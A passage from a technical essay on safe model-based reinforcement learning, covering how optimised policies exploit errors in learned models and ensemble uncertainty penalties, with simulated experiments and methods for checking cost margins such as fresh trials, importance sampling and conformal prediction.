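$$\Pr\big(J_c(\hat\pi(D)) > d\big) = \mathbb E_D\Big[\Pr\big(J_c(\hat\pi(D)) > d \,\big|\, D\big)\Big] \le \delta .$$

Given $D$, the chosen policy is fixed, so the inner probability is one the planner has already checked. It does not depend on the number of candidates, so no $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ is needed. The probability on the left is an average over both the data and worlds drawn from the prior, whereas in the optimizer's curse the true values are fixed and the average is over the estimates alone.

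Senn illustrated the argument with 1,000 simulated trials, each testing ten drugs. The drugs' true effects had variance 1 and the measurement noise had variance 4, so the correct Bayesian estimate is a fifth of the measured effect. In 500 trials he took one of the ten drugs at random, and in the other 500 he took the drug with the highest measurement. The slope of true effect against measured effect was 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the selected ones. The same correction was therefore right for both groups, although the selected drugs had higher measurements.

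The correction comes from the prior. In the example of the 1,000 policies, every true cost is 30, so an agent with a correct prior would know this and accept none of them, whatever the forecasts. Suppose instead that half of all policies truly cost 20 and half cost 30, with an error of 5 as before. The posterior probability of a cost of 30 is at most 5% when the forecast is at most 17.6. If the planner accepts every policy with a forecast of 17.6 or less, about 2% of those it accepts are over budget, however many it examines. But if 99% of policies actually cost 30, the prior is wrong, and 68% of the policies the planner accepts under the same rule are over budget.

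To counter the optimizer's curse, Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior before ranking the options, which pulls extreme estimates back. Ben-Haim asks in notes where the necessary distributions would come from. There is some evidence that a reasonable prior helps in practice. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, analysed 167 real experiments that each had a replication. Average error was 21% lower than for the raw estimates with a method that shrinks each estimate by its own amount, and 12% lower with a simpler shrinkage method. Coverage of the 90% intervals was between 91% and 92% for all three, so these data are evidence for better point estimates but provide little evidence about margins. The experiments also had known standard errors, which learned cost forecasts lack.

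### Where approximate networks break the conditions

The reply holds only if the prior describes the world, but designers usually choose a network's prior over weights for convenience. A very wide prior gives almost no protection. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) discusses Dawid's example of a measurement $y$ whose noise has variance 1, with a prior centred on 0 with variance $\lambda^2$. The posterior mean is $y\lambda^2/(1+\lambda^2)$, which is half of $y$ when $\lambda = 1$ and 99% of $y$ when $\lambda = 10$. With the wide prior, the Bayesian estimate is almost the same as the raw measurement, and it is unbiased after selection only if true values vary that much. An ordinary ensemble has no explicit prior over costs, and averaging its members does not pull a lucky forecast back towards anything.

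The prior also has to describe what the candidates share. In an example from Senn, the noise variance is one half, and the highest of 100 drugs measures 3 while the others average 1. If the prior treats the drugs' effects as independent, the best estimate for the highest drug is 2. If it treats all the drugs as having the same unknown effect, the best estimate is about 1.01. Both priors assign the same distribution to the effect of any single drug. For the robot, a floor that is slipperier than the networks predict makes every route worse than estimated, and a posterior that treats the routes' errors as independent will misjudge how much to correct. If no setting of the weights can represent a floor condition, every posterior gives that condition zero probability.

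The posterior must also take into account everything that influenced the choice. Mudd and colleagues simulate a case in which selection depends on two correlated quantities but the analysis considers only one. In safe reinforcement learning, the planner selects on reward as well as cost. If hurried policies earn more and also collide more, a high predicted reward is evidence of a high true cost, and a cost critic trained separately from the reward critic may not use that evidence. Mudd and colleagues also distinguish between experiments that each test a different change to a product and repeated experiments on a single change. In the second case, an analyst who uses only the experiments that passed must correct for the selection, even with a Bayesian analysis. A designer who trains a dozen agents for the same warehouse, each on its own data, and keeps only the ones whose forecasts were within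 budget must make the same correction unless the final estimate uses all twelve data sets.

Approximating the posterior adds further errors. If the result is too narrow for 1% of policies, the planner has the same problem as in the example of the ten understated spreads, except that the approximation causes it instead of the shared error.

Even an exact posterior does not protect a planner that optimises against a handful of samples from it. The one-in-six failure rate for the worst of five sampled models applies only to a policy fixed before the sampling. Suppose that 1,000 policies each have an exact posterior for their cost with mean 25 and standard deviation 5, and the budget is 25. Each has a 50% chance of being over budget, so a planner that knew the full posterior would reject them all at any sensible tolerance. A planner that draws five models and accepts a policy if all five predict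 a cost within budget accepts each policy with probability 1/32, or about 31 of the 1,000. Each accepted policy still has a 50% chance of being over budget, because the five samples add no information about the true cost beyond what is in the posterior. Costs predicted by the same sampled model are correlated across policies, so the planner can make fewer distinct mistakes than this count suggests. An ensemble provides no fresh samples, so the planner optimises against the same few networks at every step until the designer retrains them.

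## Experiments on policies that exploit the uncertainty estimate

If optimizing for reward leads to regions where the safety margin is too small, this should be visible in trained policies. Researchers have more closely studied the simpler case of a policy exploiting a model with no margin.

### How a policy outgrows its model

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, trained a dynamics model on the states that one policy had visited. They then kept improving the policy without retraining the model, and measured the model's error under each new policy. The error grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, but it grew more slowly when the model was trained on more data.

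They also proved a bound on how far a policy's real-world return can fall below the return the model predicts. The bound depends on the model's average error and on the largest difference between the old and new policies' action probabilities, both measured as total variation distances. If both distances are 0.01, the discount factor is 0.99 and no reward exceeds 1, the bound allows a shortfall of about 598, although no policy can earn more than 100 in that setting.

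The bound becomes more useful if each simulation is short and starts from a state that the robot has really visited. For simulations of $k$ steps, the possible loss (after collecting terms) is

$$2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\,\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{k\,\epsilon'}{1-\gamma}\right],$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\epsilon_\pi$ is the difference between the two policies and $\epsilon'$ is the model's error under the current policy. Longer simulations shrink the first term and enlarge the second. Adding a step reduces the possible loss as long as $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$ exceeds $\epsilon'$. With $\epsilon_\pi = 0.1$ and $\epsilon' = 0.05$, the best length is 69 steps. With $\epsilon' = 0.095$ it is six steps, and once $\epsilon'$ reaches 0.1 the agent does best to ignore the model. Everything therefore depends on how wrong the model is in the places where the current policy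 goes.

Janner and colleagues use an ensemble of dynamics models but do not penalise uncertainty. The simulation picks one network at random for each step, so the policy can exploit a single network's error only on the steps that use that network. They report that an ensemble combined with short simulations was enough to prevent model exploitation on their tasks. Their agent also kept collecting real data, which corrects the model in the states the policy visits. An agent trained offline on a fixed data set gets no such correction, so methods such as MOPO penalise uncertainty.

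### Replaying exploitative policies in the true simulator

Lu and colleagues tested whether the usual uncertainty scores still track the model's error when a policy has exploited the model. They used two simulated robots (the running HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper) and public data sets collected by policies ranging from random to expert.

In the first test, called Transfer, an ensemble was trained on one data set and its errors were measured on the other data sets from the same robot. These inputs are unfamiliar to the ensemble, but the policies that produced them were trained without it, so they had not learned to exploit its errors.

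In the second test, called True Model-Based, Lu and colleagues trained policies inside the learned model for 500 iterations with no penalty, starting from four random seeds. They selected the five policies whose predicted return most exceeded their return in the real simulator. They then used these policies to generate trajectories in the model and recorded every uncertainty score at every step. To measure the true error, they loaded each imagined state and action into the real simulator and took the squared difference between the predicted next state and the one the simulator produced.

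The table gives the rank correlation between each score and this error, averaged over data sets. The last two scores compare the probabilities that the members assign to outcomes. One is the variance of the members' log-likelihoods for one sampled next state, and the other measures how far one member's prediction is from the combined prediction of the rest.

| Score | HalfCheetah, other policies' data | HalfCheetah, exploitative policies | Hopper, other policies' data | Hopper, exploitative policies |
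|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted noise | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The correlation for the ensemble standard deviation fell by 0.21 on HalfCheetah, about twenty times its variation between seeds, but did not change on Hopper. The largest pairwise difference, which leaves out predicted noise, gave nearly the same results. Lu and colleagues call the HalfCheetah result relatively poor and say designers need better penalties for the errors that arise when a policy trains in a model.

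If spread and error are jointly Gaussian after a suitable change of scale, then for two steps picked at random, the one with the larger spread also has the larger error 81% of the time when the rank correlation is 0.82. This drops to 72% when the correlation falls to 0.61, compared with 50% for guessing.

Exploitative policies can be a poor test if they all find the same flaw. Lu and colleagues checked for this on one Hopper data set by projecting 10,000 imagined steps and 10,000 recorded ones into two dimensions. The imagined steps were about as varied as the recorded ones, with some overlapping the recorded data and others lying where it was sparse.

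Several details limit what these results show about safety. The model sometimes generated states that the robot could never reach, and the simulator still computed a next state for nearly all of them, though states with very large values had to be clipped first. On one HalfCheetah data set, Lu and colleagues believe that their policy failed to exploit the model, so the HalfCheetah average probably mixes exploitative and ordinary behaviour. The error is also measured on the next state, so a large error may have no effect on cost, while a small one near a shelf may cause a collision.

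### Confident errors and sudden errors

A fall from 0.82 to 0.61 can happen in two ways, with opposite consequences for a policy that trains against the penalty.

If the link between spread and error weakens slightly everywhere, a policy that keeps to the quarter of steps with the lowest spread still avoids nearly all large errors. Under the Gaussian assumption, that quarter contains only about 0.2% of the worst 1% of errors.

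Alternatively, the link between spread and error may stay as strong as before on 96% of steps, while on the other 4% the lowest spreads coincide with the largest errors. The rank correlation is also 0.61 in this case, but the penalty would steer the policy toward the largest errors.

Another experiment by Lu and colleagues helps to tell these apart. They noticed that the typical error rises with the length of an imagined trajectory, but on any single trajectory the error spikes and often falls back. They labelled a step as a spike if its error was in the top 10%, 5% or 1%, and measured how well each score identified the spikes.

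A randomly chosen spike had a higher ensemble standard deviation than a randomly chosen ordinary step 90%, 91% and 93% of the time at the three levels, averaged over both robots. Even if the figure for Hopper at the 5% level was 100%, the figure for HalfCheetah must have been at least 82%. So at most 18% of HalfCheetah's spikes, or 0.9% of its steps, can have had a lower standard deviation than every ordinary step.

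That excludes a confident-error rate as high as 4%, which is encouraging for ensembles. A rate of nearly 1% remains possible, though, and can be enough for an optimiser to exploit. In the earlier example with 1,000 policies over budget, the 1% with an understated spread made up almost all of those that passed a strict margin.

The spike test also shows that catching most large errors would produce many false alarms. Averaged over alarm thresholds, the share of alarms that were real spikes was 55% at the 10% level and 25% at the 1% level. Suppose a trip of 1,000 steps contains ten spikes, and the scores of spikes and ordinary steps follow Gaussians of equal width that match the 93% figure. A threshold low enough to catch nine of the ten spikes would also flag about 210 ordinary steps. A planner that avoided every flagged step would lose about a fifth of its options in order to avoid nine spikes.

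Distance from the data would also have missed some of the spikes. Lu and colleagues point out a spike on one Hopper trajectory at a step that closely resembled the training data.

### What the replay leaves untested

The five policies trained with no penalty on spread, so they exploited the model's errors wherever these raised the predicted return, whether or not the networks disagreed there. A policy trained with the penalty is left mainly with the errors on which the networks agree. The replay measures how common such errors are in the regions that unpenalized policies reach, but not how many a policy reaches when its training rewards finding them.

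Running the same replay on policies trained with the penalty, at several values of the multiplier, would settle whether they exploit it. If the penalty works, the gap between predicted and true return should shrink as the multiplier rises, and the remaining errors should be small. If policies exploit the penalty, the gap should stop shrinking at some multiplier, and the remaining errors should cluster at steps with a low spread. Lu and colleagues report returns for the policies they trained with a penalty, but not this comparison.

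### A hazard that the data never contained

Confident agreement can arise without any optimisation, as a small example in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) shows. An agent chooses once between two actions with a cost budget of zero. The safe action has a reward and cost of 0, and the unsafe action has a reward and cost of 1. The cost model learned from data in which the unsafe event never occurred, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both actions.

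The agent maximises predicted reward minus $\beta$ times predicted cost, where $\beta$ is a weight that rises by a fixed step whenever the measured cost exceeds the budget. The safe action scores $0 - \beta\cdot 0 = 0$ and the unsafe one scores $1 - \beta\cdot 0 = 1$, so the agent takes the unsafe action. The measured cost is 1, so $\beta$ rises. But the cost model predicts zero cost for both actions, so raising $\beta$ changes neither score. The agent keeps taking the unsafe action, and $\beta$ grows without limit.

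Replacing the example's single cost model with an ensemble may not help. If five networks all learned from data with no collisions, they can all predict a cost of 0 for both actions. Their spread is then 0, so the margin is 0 no matter how large the multiplier is.

Suppose instead that the networks differ very slightly. A warehouse robot has a budget of 0.1 collisions per trip, and its route passes a glass door that it hits every time. The five networks predict 0 collisions on this route, with a spread of 0.001. The margin reaches the budget only when the multiplier reaches 100. With a feedback rule like CAP's and a step size of 0.1, each collision raises the multiplier by 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09, so the robot would hit the door more than 1,100 times before it changed its route.

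The example is harsher than practice in one respect, since it keeps the cost prediction fixed. A real agent would add the first collision to its data and retrain, which would raise the predicted cost at the door. Retraining helps less when the hazard causes collisions only occasionally, because a few collisions among thousands of safe passes can have little effect on the prediction.

A margin based on disagreement about the next state, as in ACTSAFE, also avoids the problem in the example if the robot has never been near the door, because its dynamics networks will probably disagree there. If the robot has often driven past the door at low speed, those networks may agree too.

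### Simulated costs that come out too low

Shmueli and Shperberg also measured how much a learned model underestimates the cost of a policy trained in it. Their method, CA-MAMBA, trains teams of agents on simulated reward and cost. It uses one network, not an ensemble, for each kind of prediction, and it adjusts the weight $\beta$ using the cost of real episodes.

They show that the gap between a policy's real and simulated cost over $H$ steps is exactly

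$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(B_c(t)+\gamma B_V(t)\big).$$

The term $B_c(t)$ is the average error in the predicted cost of step $t$. The term $B_V(t)$ is the average error in the model's prediction of where the team goes next, measured only by its effect on the remaining predicted cost. Both averages are over the states the real system visits, and errors of opposite sign cancel.

Over windows of 14 steps, the simulated cost was lower than the real cost in 17 of 18 training runs. The exception was a run in which the real cost was close to zero. In a battle between two squads of eight soldiers in the video game StarCraft, where each lost soldier counts as cost, the simulation underestimated the real cost by 33%. In a version of HalfCheetah with a speed limit and a cost budget of 25, it underestimated the real cost by 35%, so holding the simulated cost at 25 would allow a real cost of about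 38.

The separate terms show where the problem arose. On the StarCraft task, the error in predicted cost on stored data was below 1% of the real cost, so the cost network was nearly right about the situations the team had been in. Most of the shortfall apparently came from a dynamics model that moved the simulated team into situations with lower costs than the real ones. Testing only the cost network on stored data would have shown almost no error.

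Exploitation would produce a gap in this direction, because a policy trained to lower its simulated cost benefits wherever the model is too optimistic. But a model that blurs rare events can also predict too little cost even for a policy that never trained against it. Shmueli and Shperberg do not report the gap for such a policy, so their figures cannot separate the two causes.

They also tried to turn the formula into a safety margin. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 14 steps, the margin is 13.1 times the average cost error, plus 83.2 times the average transition error (a total variation distance) times the largest possible cost of a step. A transition error above 0.16 already makes the margin larger than any gap that could occur. From the recorded data, they could only bound the error of each agent's predicted transition by a number above 1, which is uninformative because a total variation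 distance never exceeds 1. The error bound therefore can't provide a usable margin for these models.

They set the weight on cost from measured cost instead of simulated cost. On the StarCraft task with a budget of zero losses, the weight reached 0.54 and the team lost an average of 2.05 soldiers per battle. With simulated cost, the weight reached only 0.22 and the team lost 2.49. This difference is suggestive at best, because each version had only three runs and the standard deviation was about 0.4. With the weight fixed at zero, the team lost 5.28, so simulated cost was useful even though it was too low.

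Wang and colleagues add that a policy trained in simulation may no longer use the model once deployed, yet it keeps the biases it learned in simulation. A robot running such a policy computes no ensemble spread unless the designer keeps the ensemble running alongside it.

### Wrong dynamics and wrong distances

Errors in a model can also make a planner too cautious. *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of different errors in a simple task, where a point robot had to reach a goal without entering a forbidden disk or leaving a square workspace. The planner sampled action sequences in repeated rounds, much as CAP's does, and favoured those predicted to satisfy the constraints.

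The planner had different information in each version. The table gives the robot's closest approach to the goal and its smallest distance to the disk and to the workspace boundary, across five random seeds. A negative distance means the robot broke the constraint.

| What the planner had | Closest to goal | Smallest distance to disk | Smallest distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 0.21 | −0.85 | 0.64 |
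| Exact distances, exact dynamics | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Distances learned by a network | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Learned distances, with training data only from left of the disk | 3.31 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Exact distances plus random noise | 3.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Exact distances, speed wrong by 80% in the dynamics | 0.23 | −0.27 | −0.45 |

When the distances were wrong, the robot stopped far short of the goal but violated no constraints. When the dynamics were wrong, it reached the goal but violated a constraint in three of the five runs. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues conclude that errors in the constraint signal make the planner too conservative, while errors in the dynamics make it dangerously overconfident.

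The result for wrong dynamics fits the StarCraft measurements. The planner knows exactly where the disk is but mispredicts where the robot will be, so every plan that looks safe is safe only for a robot that moves as the planner predicts. An ensemble would have helped only if its members had disagreed about the speed.

The result for wrong distances seems less general. A plan passes only if its worst step passes. In this experiment, the noise is independent at each of eight planned steps and has a standard deviation of 0.35, so the worst step looks about 0.5 too close to the disk on average. This makes the planner more cautious. The planner also has little to exploit if the noise changes each time it checks a plan. A neural network's error stays the same every time, so a search can find where the error is favourable and stay there.

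The network trained on one side of the disk also happened to err toward caution, predicting danger in places that were safe. In Shmueli and Shperberg's example, the cost model underestimates the danger and the agent takes the unsafe action. The direction of the error depends on how the network extrapolates.

Roldan Sanchez and colleagues also ran their planner on a harder task, in which a robot pushes a block towards a goal past an obstacle that fills part of a lane. They gave the obstacle constraint priority over the lane constraint. The robot was in the obstacle on 0.5% of steps when it planned with the exact simulator, and on 10.4% when it planned with a learned model of camera images and learned constraint classifiers, although the classifiers separated safe from unsafe situations well. When the lane constraint had priority instead, lane violations fell from 10.3% to 3.2%. The planner's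 settings may also have differed between the two experiments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model error, but it shows that a planner using learned signals is not always cautious.

### Policies trained against an offline penalty

Lu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about policies trained against the spread. They started from MOPO, which penalises the largest predicted noise, simulates at most five steps at a time, and originally used a penalty multiplier of 1 or 5. They then used an automatic search to choose the uncertainty score, the penalty multiplier, the number of networks and the length of the simulations for each of twelve data sets from three robots.

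The average score, on a scale where 100 is expert performance, rose from 34.2 to 65.2, and the improvement was statistically significant on nine of the twelve data sets. For two Hopper data sets, the search chose penalty multipliers of 37 and 39 and simulations of more than 40 steps, and the scores rose from 17.3 to 69.3 and from 24.9 to 105.8. Long simulations give a policy more opportunity to exploit the model, so these results are strong evidence that a large enough penalty can limit exploitation on such tasks.

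On one data set from the third robot, the two-legged Walker2d, the search chose a much smaller multiplier of 0.99 with simulations of 37 steps, and the score rose from 46.2 to 97.1. A multiplier of 39 had worked for Hopper, so a good value for one robot may be a poor guide to the best value for another.

The search presumably compared settings by running the policies in the real simulator, since Lu and colleagues say they look forward to evaluation without access to the environment. For a robot with a cost budget, such a search would cause real collisions while looking for the multiplier. They also tried a version with less tuning, which used simulations of 20 steps, the ensemble standard deviation as the score and a multiplier that adjusted itself during training towards one fixed target. With a single setting for all the same data sets, it averaged 49.0, 43% above MOPO.

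Other offline methods get this benefit without using the spread. MOReL, which penalises the largest pairwise difference between members, averaged 64.4, though on a newer release of the data that contains better trajectories. COMBO, which trains its value estimates to be conservative instead of using model uncertainty, averaged 64.1. Lu and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison with MOReL. In theory, MOReL ends a simulated trip in a state with a large negative reward when the networks disagree too much, but they could not find that state in its published code. They say it is unclear whether MOReL does well because of its pessimism or despite it.

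These results agree with the earlier tests that removed the margin from safe methods such as CAP. If policies routinely defeated the penalty, the gains from adding it would be hard to explain. Policies therefore probably exploit the spread only in particular places, and the penalty does more good than harm on simulated running robots with plentiful data.

The evidence is much weaker for rare events. The score on a running task averages over thousands of similar steps, so a policy can occasionally exploit a small error without lowering the score much, whereas a single confident error, for example at a glass door, can use up a cost budget.

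Lu and colleagues also tested their tuned method on a simulated hand that spins a pen or swings a hammer, where rewards are sparse and the data cover only a narrow range of behaviour. CQL, an offline method with no dynamics model, scored much higher on the expert data, with 107.0 against 50.6 for the pen and 86.7 against 23.3 for the hammer. They suspect that the learned model fails to capture sparse rewards. Sparse costs pose the same difficulty for a model, but a policy that misses a rare cost has an accident rather than just a lower score.

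## Ways to check or repair the margin

A designer can check whether a margin is wide enough only with evidence that the planner has not already used in its search. New trips with the finished policy provide this evidence directly. If new trips would cause too many collisions, the designer can reuse old trips, limit how much the policy may change, or run a simulator long enough to bound the sampling error.

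### Testing the finished policy on fresh trials

Suppose the designer freezes the policy and runs it for $n$ independent trips without a violation. If the true violation rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean run would be $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.01$ this falls below 5% when

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

so 299 clean trips support a violation rate below 1% at 95% confidence. For small rates the number is about $3/p$, and a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean trips.

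The argument does not involve the model, the ensemble or the margin. It also holds regardless of how many policies the planner compared, because the trips took place after the planner chose one.

Requiring no violations is strict. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.5% is good enough, but it completes 299 trips without a violation only 22% of the time. Allowing one violation raises the required number of trips to 473, and allowing two raises it to 628. The designer has to choose how many violations to allow before the test starts.

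A cost budget limits the average cost, and a count of clean trips may not show that a policy meets it. If a trip ends at the first collision and each collision costs 1, the expected cost equals the violation rate, so 29 clean trips support a budget of 0.1. If a trip can include many collisions, a policy that is clean on 99% of trips and has a cost of 1,000 on each of the rest has an average cost of 10.

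Testing several candidates brings back the selection problem. If ten policies each have a violation rate of exactly 1%, each has a 5% chance of completing 299 clean trips, and the chance that at least one does is 40%. Dividing the permitted 5% error among $K$ candidates corrects for this, and each then needs $\ln(0.05/K)/\ln 0.99$ clean trips.

| Candidates tested | Clean trips needed per candidate |
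|---|---|
| 1 | 299 |
| 10 | 528 |
| 100 | 757 |
| 1,000 | 986 |

The designer can save trips by using the model's forecasts to pick one candidate and testing only that one. If it fails and the designer retrains it, the new version counts as another candidate. To keep the total error within 5%, the designer can allow 2.5% for the first test and halve the allowance for each later test. The first three tests require 368, 437 and 505 clean trips.

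The main drawback is that failures during the test can cause real damage. A policy with a 5% violation rate has its first violation after 20 trips on average. Simulated trips avoid the damage, but they measure the violation rate only in the simulator. The trips must also resemble later use, since 299 trips in a dry week don't test the policy on a wet floor.

### Evaluating a policy from logged trips

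A designer can sometimes estimate a new policy's cost from trips that an old policy has already made. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use importance sampling, which gives more weight to logged trips that the new policy would make more often. For a logged trip under the old policy $\pi$, the estimate of the new policy's cost is

$$\hat\rho = \prod_t \frac{\pi'(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}\;\sum_t \gamma^t c_t .$$

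The probability of a whole trip also includes the probabilities of the transitions between states. These depend only on the environment, so they are the same for both policies and cancel in the ratio. The method therefore needs no dynamics model.

Berducci and Grosu split the logged trips into two parts. They improve the policy on one part and compute $\hat\rho$ for each trip in the other. If these $n$ estimates have mean $\bar\rho$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, the upper bound on the cost is

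$$\bar\rho + \frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,t_{1-\delta,\,n-1},$$

where $t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}$ comes from Student's t distribution. They release the new policy if the bound is below a threshold, which can be the budget or the old policy's estimated cost. Otherwise they keep training, and if no candidate passes they keep the old policy.

The weights become unstable on long trips. If the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each step, and the new one chooses them with probabilities of 60% and 40%, each step multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight after $T$ steps is $1.04^T$, which is about 1.5 for 10 steps, 50 for 100 and 2,550 for 200. Roughly 2,550 logged trips of 200 steps then give as much information as one trip with the new policy.

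The median weight after 200 steps is only 0.017, so a few rare trips make up most of the average. If the log lacks them, the mean and the standard deviation are both too low. The bound is then too low as well, because it assumes the average is close to Gaussian. In the worst case, no test trip contains a collision, so every estimate, $\hat\sigma$ and the bound are all 0 for any candidate.

Berducci and Grosu's proof divides $\delta$ among several cost limits but not among candidates, although the algorithm may test one candidate after another on the same trips until one passes. The candidates are successive versions of one policy, so their errors overlap, but the true failure rate can still be above $\delta$.

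The experiment compared the method with the same kind of policy-gradient learning without the check, on a cart that balances a pole for up to 200 steps. With a well-chosen learning rate, both methods improved, and the unchecked one improved faster. With a learning rate ten times higher, the unchecked method's cost swung widely, while the checked method's expected cost kept falling. Since the check accepted updates at this trip length, those updates probably changed the action probabilities much less than in the example above.

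Berducci and Grosu also describe a version that trains the policy in an ensemble of dynamics models and then applies the same test to real trips. This could catch a policy that has exploited the ensemble, but they tested only the version without a model.

### Conformal prediction and why optimisation breaks it

Conformal prediction sets the margin from errors on held-out trips. The designer records how far the true cost exceeded the forecast on each of $n$ held-out trips and uses the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest error as the margin. With 99 trips and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 95th smallest error. If the next trip is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 trips is equally likely, its error has a 5% chance of ranking among the five largest. The margin therefore covers the next trip at least 95% of the time, whatever the distribution of the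 errors.

The designer can also rank the ratios of error to ensemble spread. This gives a multiplier $\kappa$ much like the one from recalibration on held-out data, with a small adjustment for the number of trips. As with recalibration, the 95% is an average and may not hold on every route.

Exchangeability fails once the planner optimises the policy against the model. Suppose that the forecast cost is at most 0.02 too low in the aisle and 0.09 too low on the ramp, and that the old policy used the ramp on 4% of trips. Of 300 held-out trips, 12 used the ramp, so the conformal margin, which is the 286th smallest error, is at most 0.02. The optimised policy uses the ramp on 60% of trips because the forecast cost is low there, and the margin then covers only 40% of trips.

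Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift. The training data influence which inputs come next, while the distribution of outcomes at any given input stays the same. They developed their method for protein design, where a model proposes new proteins based on its own predictions, and they also list autonomous driving as an example.

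To fix this, they weight each held-out error by the new policy's rate of visiting that input divided by the rate in the held-out data. In the warehouse, the weight is 0.6/0.04 = 15 for a ramp trip and 0.4/0.96 = 0.42 for an aisle trip. The 12 ramp trips then have a total weight of 180, and the 288 aisle trips have 120. If the next trip uses the ramp, it adds a weight of 15, so the held-out errors account for 300/315 = 95.2% of the total weight. The margin becomes 0.09, which covers the ramp.

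With only 100 held-out trips, four of them on the ramp, the held-out errors would account for 100/115 = 87% of the total weight, so no finite margin would reach 95% and the planner would have to reject the route. The margin thus provably widens where the old policy rarely went, as designers hope the ensemble's spread will.

This calculation assumes that the designer chose the policy without looking at the held-out trips. Fannjiang and colleagues also prove coverage when the same data are used to train the model and set the interval. That version recomputes the weights for every combination of left-out point and possible outcome. With 300 points and a grid of 100 outcomes, a direct implementation trains 30,100 models. For simple models such as ridge regression, 301 fits are enough, but deep networks have no such shortcut, so the designer has to split the data.

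The weights are easy to compute in protein design, where the designer knows the distribution that generates new proteins. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) notes that weighting requires a ratio that is known or very accurately estimated. For a robot, the ratio of how often two policies visit a state depends on the unknown dynamics. The ratio for a whole trip can be computed from the policies' action probabilities, but it becomes unstable over long trips, as it does in evaluation from logged data.

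### Adjusting the interval after each miss

Adaptive methods avoid the ratio by learning from mistakes as they happen. In a simple version, the margin $q$ changes after every trip by

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(m_t - \alpha),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the cost exceeded the forecast plus the margin and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is a step size. As with CAP's feedback on $\kappa$, the long-run average meets its target if the margin stays bounded. The share of misses then approaches $\alpha$, even if the policy or the floor keeps changing. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* studies this online setting, where the data distribution may shift continuously.

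The next trip may still be unsafe. Suppose the margin is 0.02, $\eta$ is 0.01 and the robot switches to the ramp for every trip. Each miss raises the margin by 0.0095, so the margin reaches 0.09 only after the eighth miss.

*Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) describes a refinement that gradually shrinks the adjustments. Its intervals are also close to the shortest possible when the data come from one fixed distribution. Shorter intervals make the robot less cautious on a stable floor, but they do not prevent misses after the floor changes.

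### Using conformal calibration to choose the policy

A designer who uses conformal intervals to select a policy creates a new dependence between the held-out data and the policy, and the coverage guarantee lapses. *Conformal Policy Control* addresses this by calibrating the choice itself. It starts from a safe policy $\pi_0$ and an optimised policy $\pi_t$, and mixes them by capping the optimised one:

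$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x) \;\propto\; \min\big(\pi_t(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big).$$

A very small $\beta$ gives the safe policy, and a large one gives the optimised policy. For each $\beta$, the method reweights the losses seen under the safe policy, adds one hypothetical case with the largest possible loss $B$, and checks that the reweighted average is at most the tolerance $\alpha$. The search raises $\beta$ from the safe end and stops at the first value that fails this check, so it cannot skip past a failure to a more aggressive policy that passes by luck.

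Suppose the safe policy takes the shortcut between the shelves on 5% of trips and the optimised policy takes it on 90%. The shortcut causes a collision 12% of the time, the longer route never does, and the tolerance is 0.1. The optimised policy would collide on 10.8% of trips. A log of 1,000 safe trips contains 50 shortcuts with, say, six collisions. If the new policy takes the shortcut with probability $p$, each logged shortcut has a weight of $20p$, and the test is

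$$\frac{(6+1)\times 20p}{1000+20p}\le 0.1 .$$

This allows $p$ up to 72%, which corresponds to $\beta \approx 5.3$ and a true collision rate of 8.7%. This limit does not depend on the forecast of 0.06 for the shortcut, so errors shared by the ensemble members do not affect it.

The theorem bounds the expected loss by $\alpha + \max(\alpha, B-\alpha)\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ measures the relative change in the chosen $\beta$ when one calibration case is replaced by another. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the bound is 0.145. The theorem covers exact weights, but the software approximates them because the exact weights take too much computation.

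The route example works because each trip involves a single choice. The guarantee depends on a stable distribution of situations, but when a robot makes many choices in a row, its own actions change the states it meets. The experiments involve single choices too. In one, a language model proposed sequences of symbols, and without control more than 80% of them soon broke the rules. Tolerances above 0.6 gave slightly better results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. In another, the method chose training examples for three prediction tasks and held violations at a target of 20%. These tolerances are much looser than a robot near people would need.

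### Limiting how far the search can go

Shorter simulations and smaller policy changes give the agent less opportunity to exploit a model's errors. The bound that Janner and colleagues use to justify short simulations relies on the model's error under the new policy, which they estimated from measurements. An earlier version of the bound used the error under the old policy. Taken literally, it implies that the best simulation length is zero, so the agent would not use the model.

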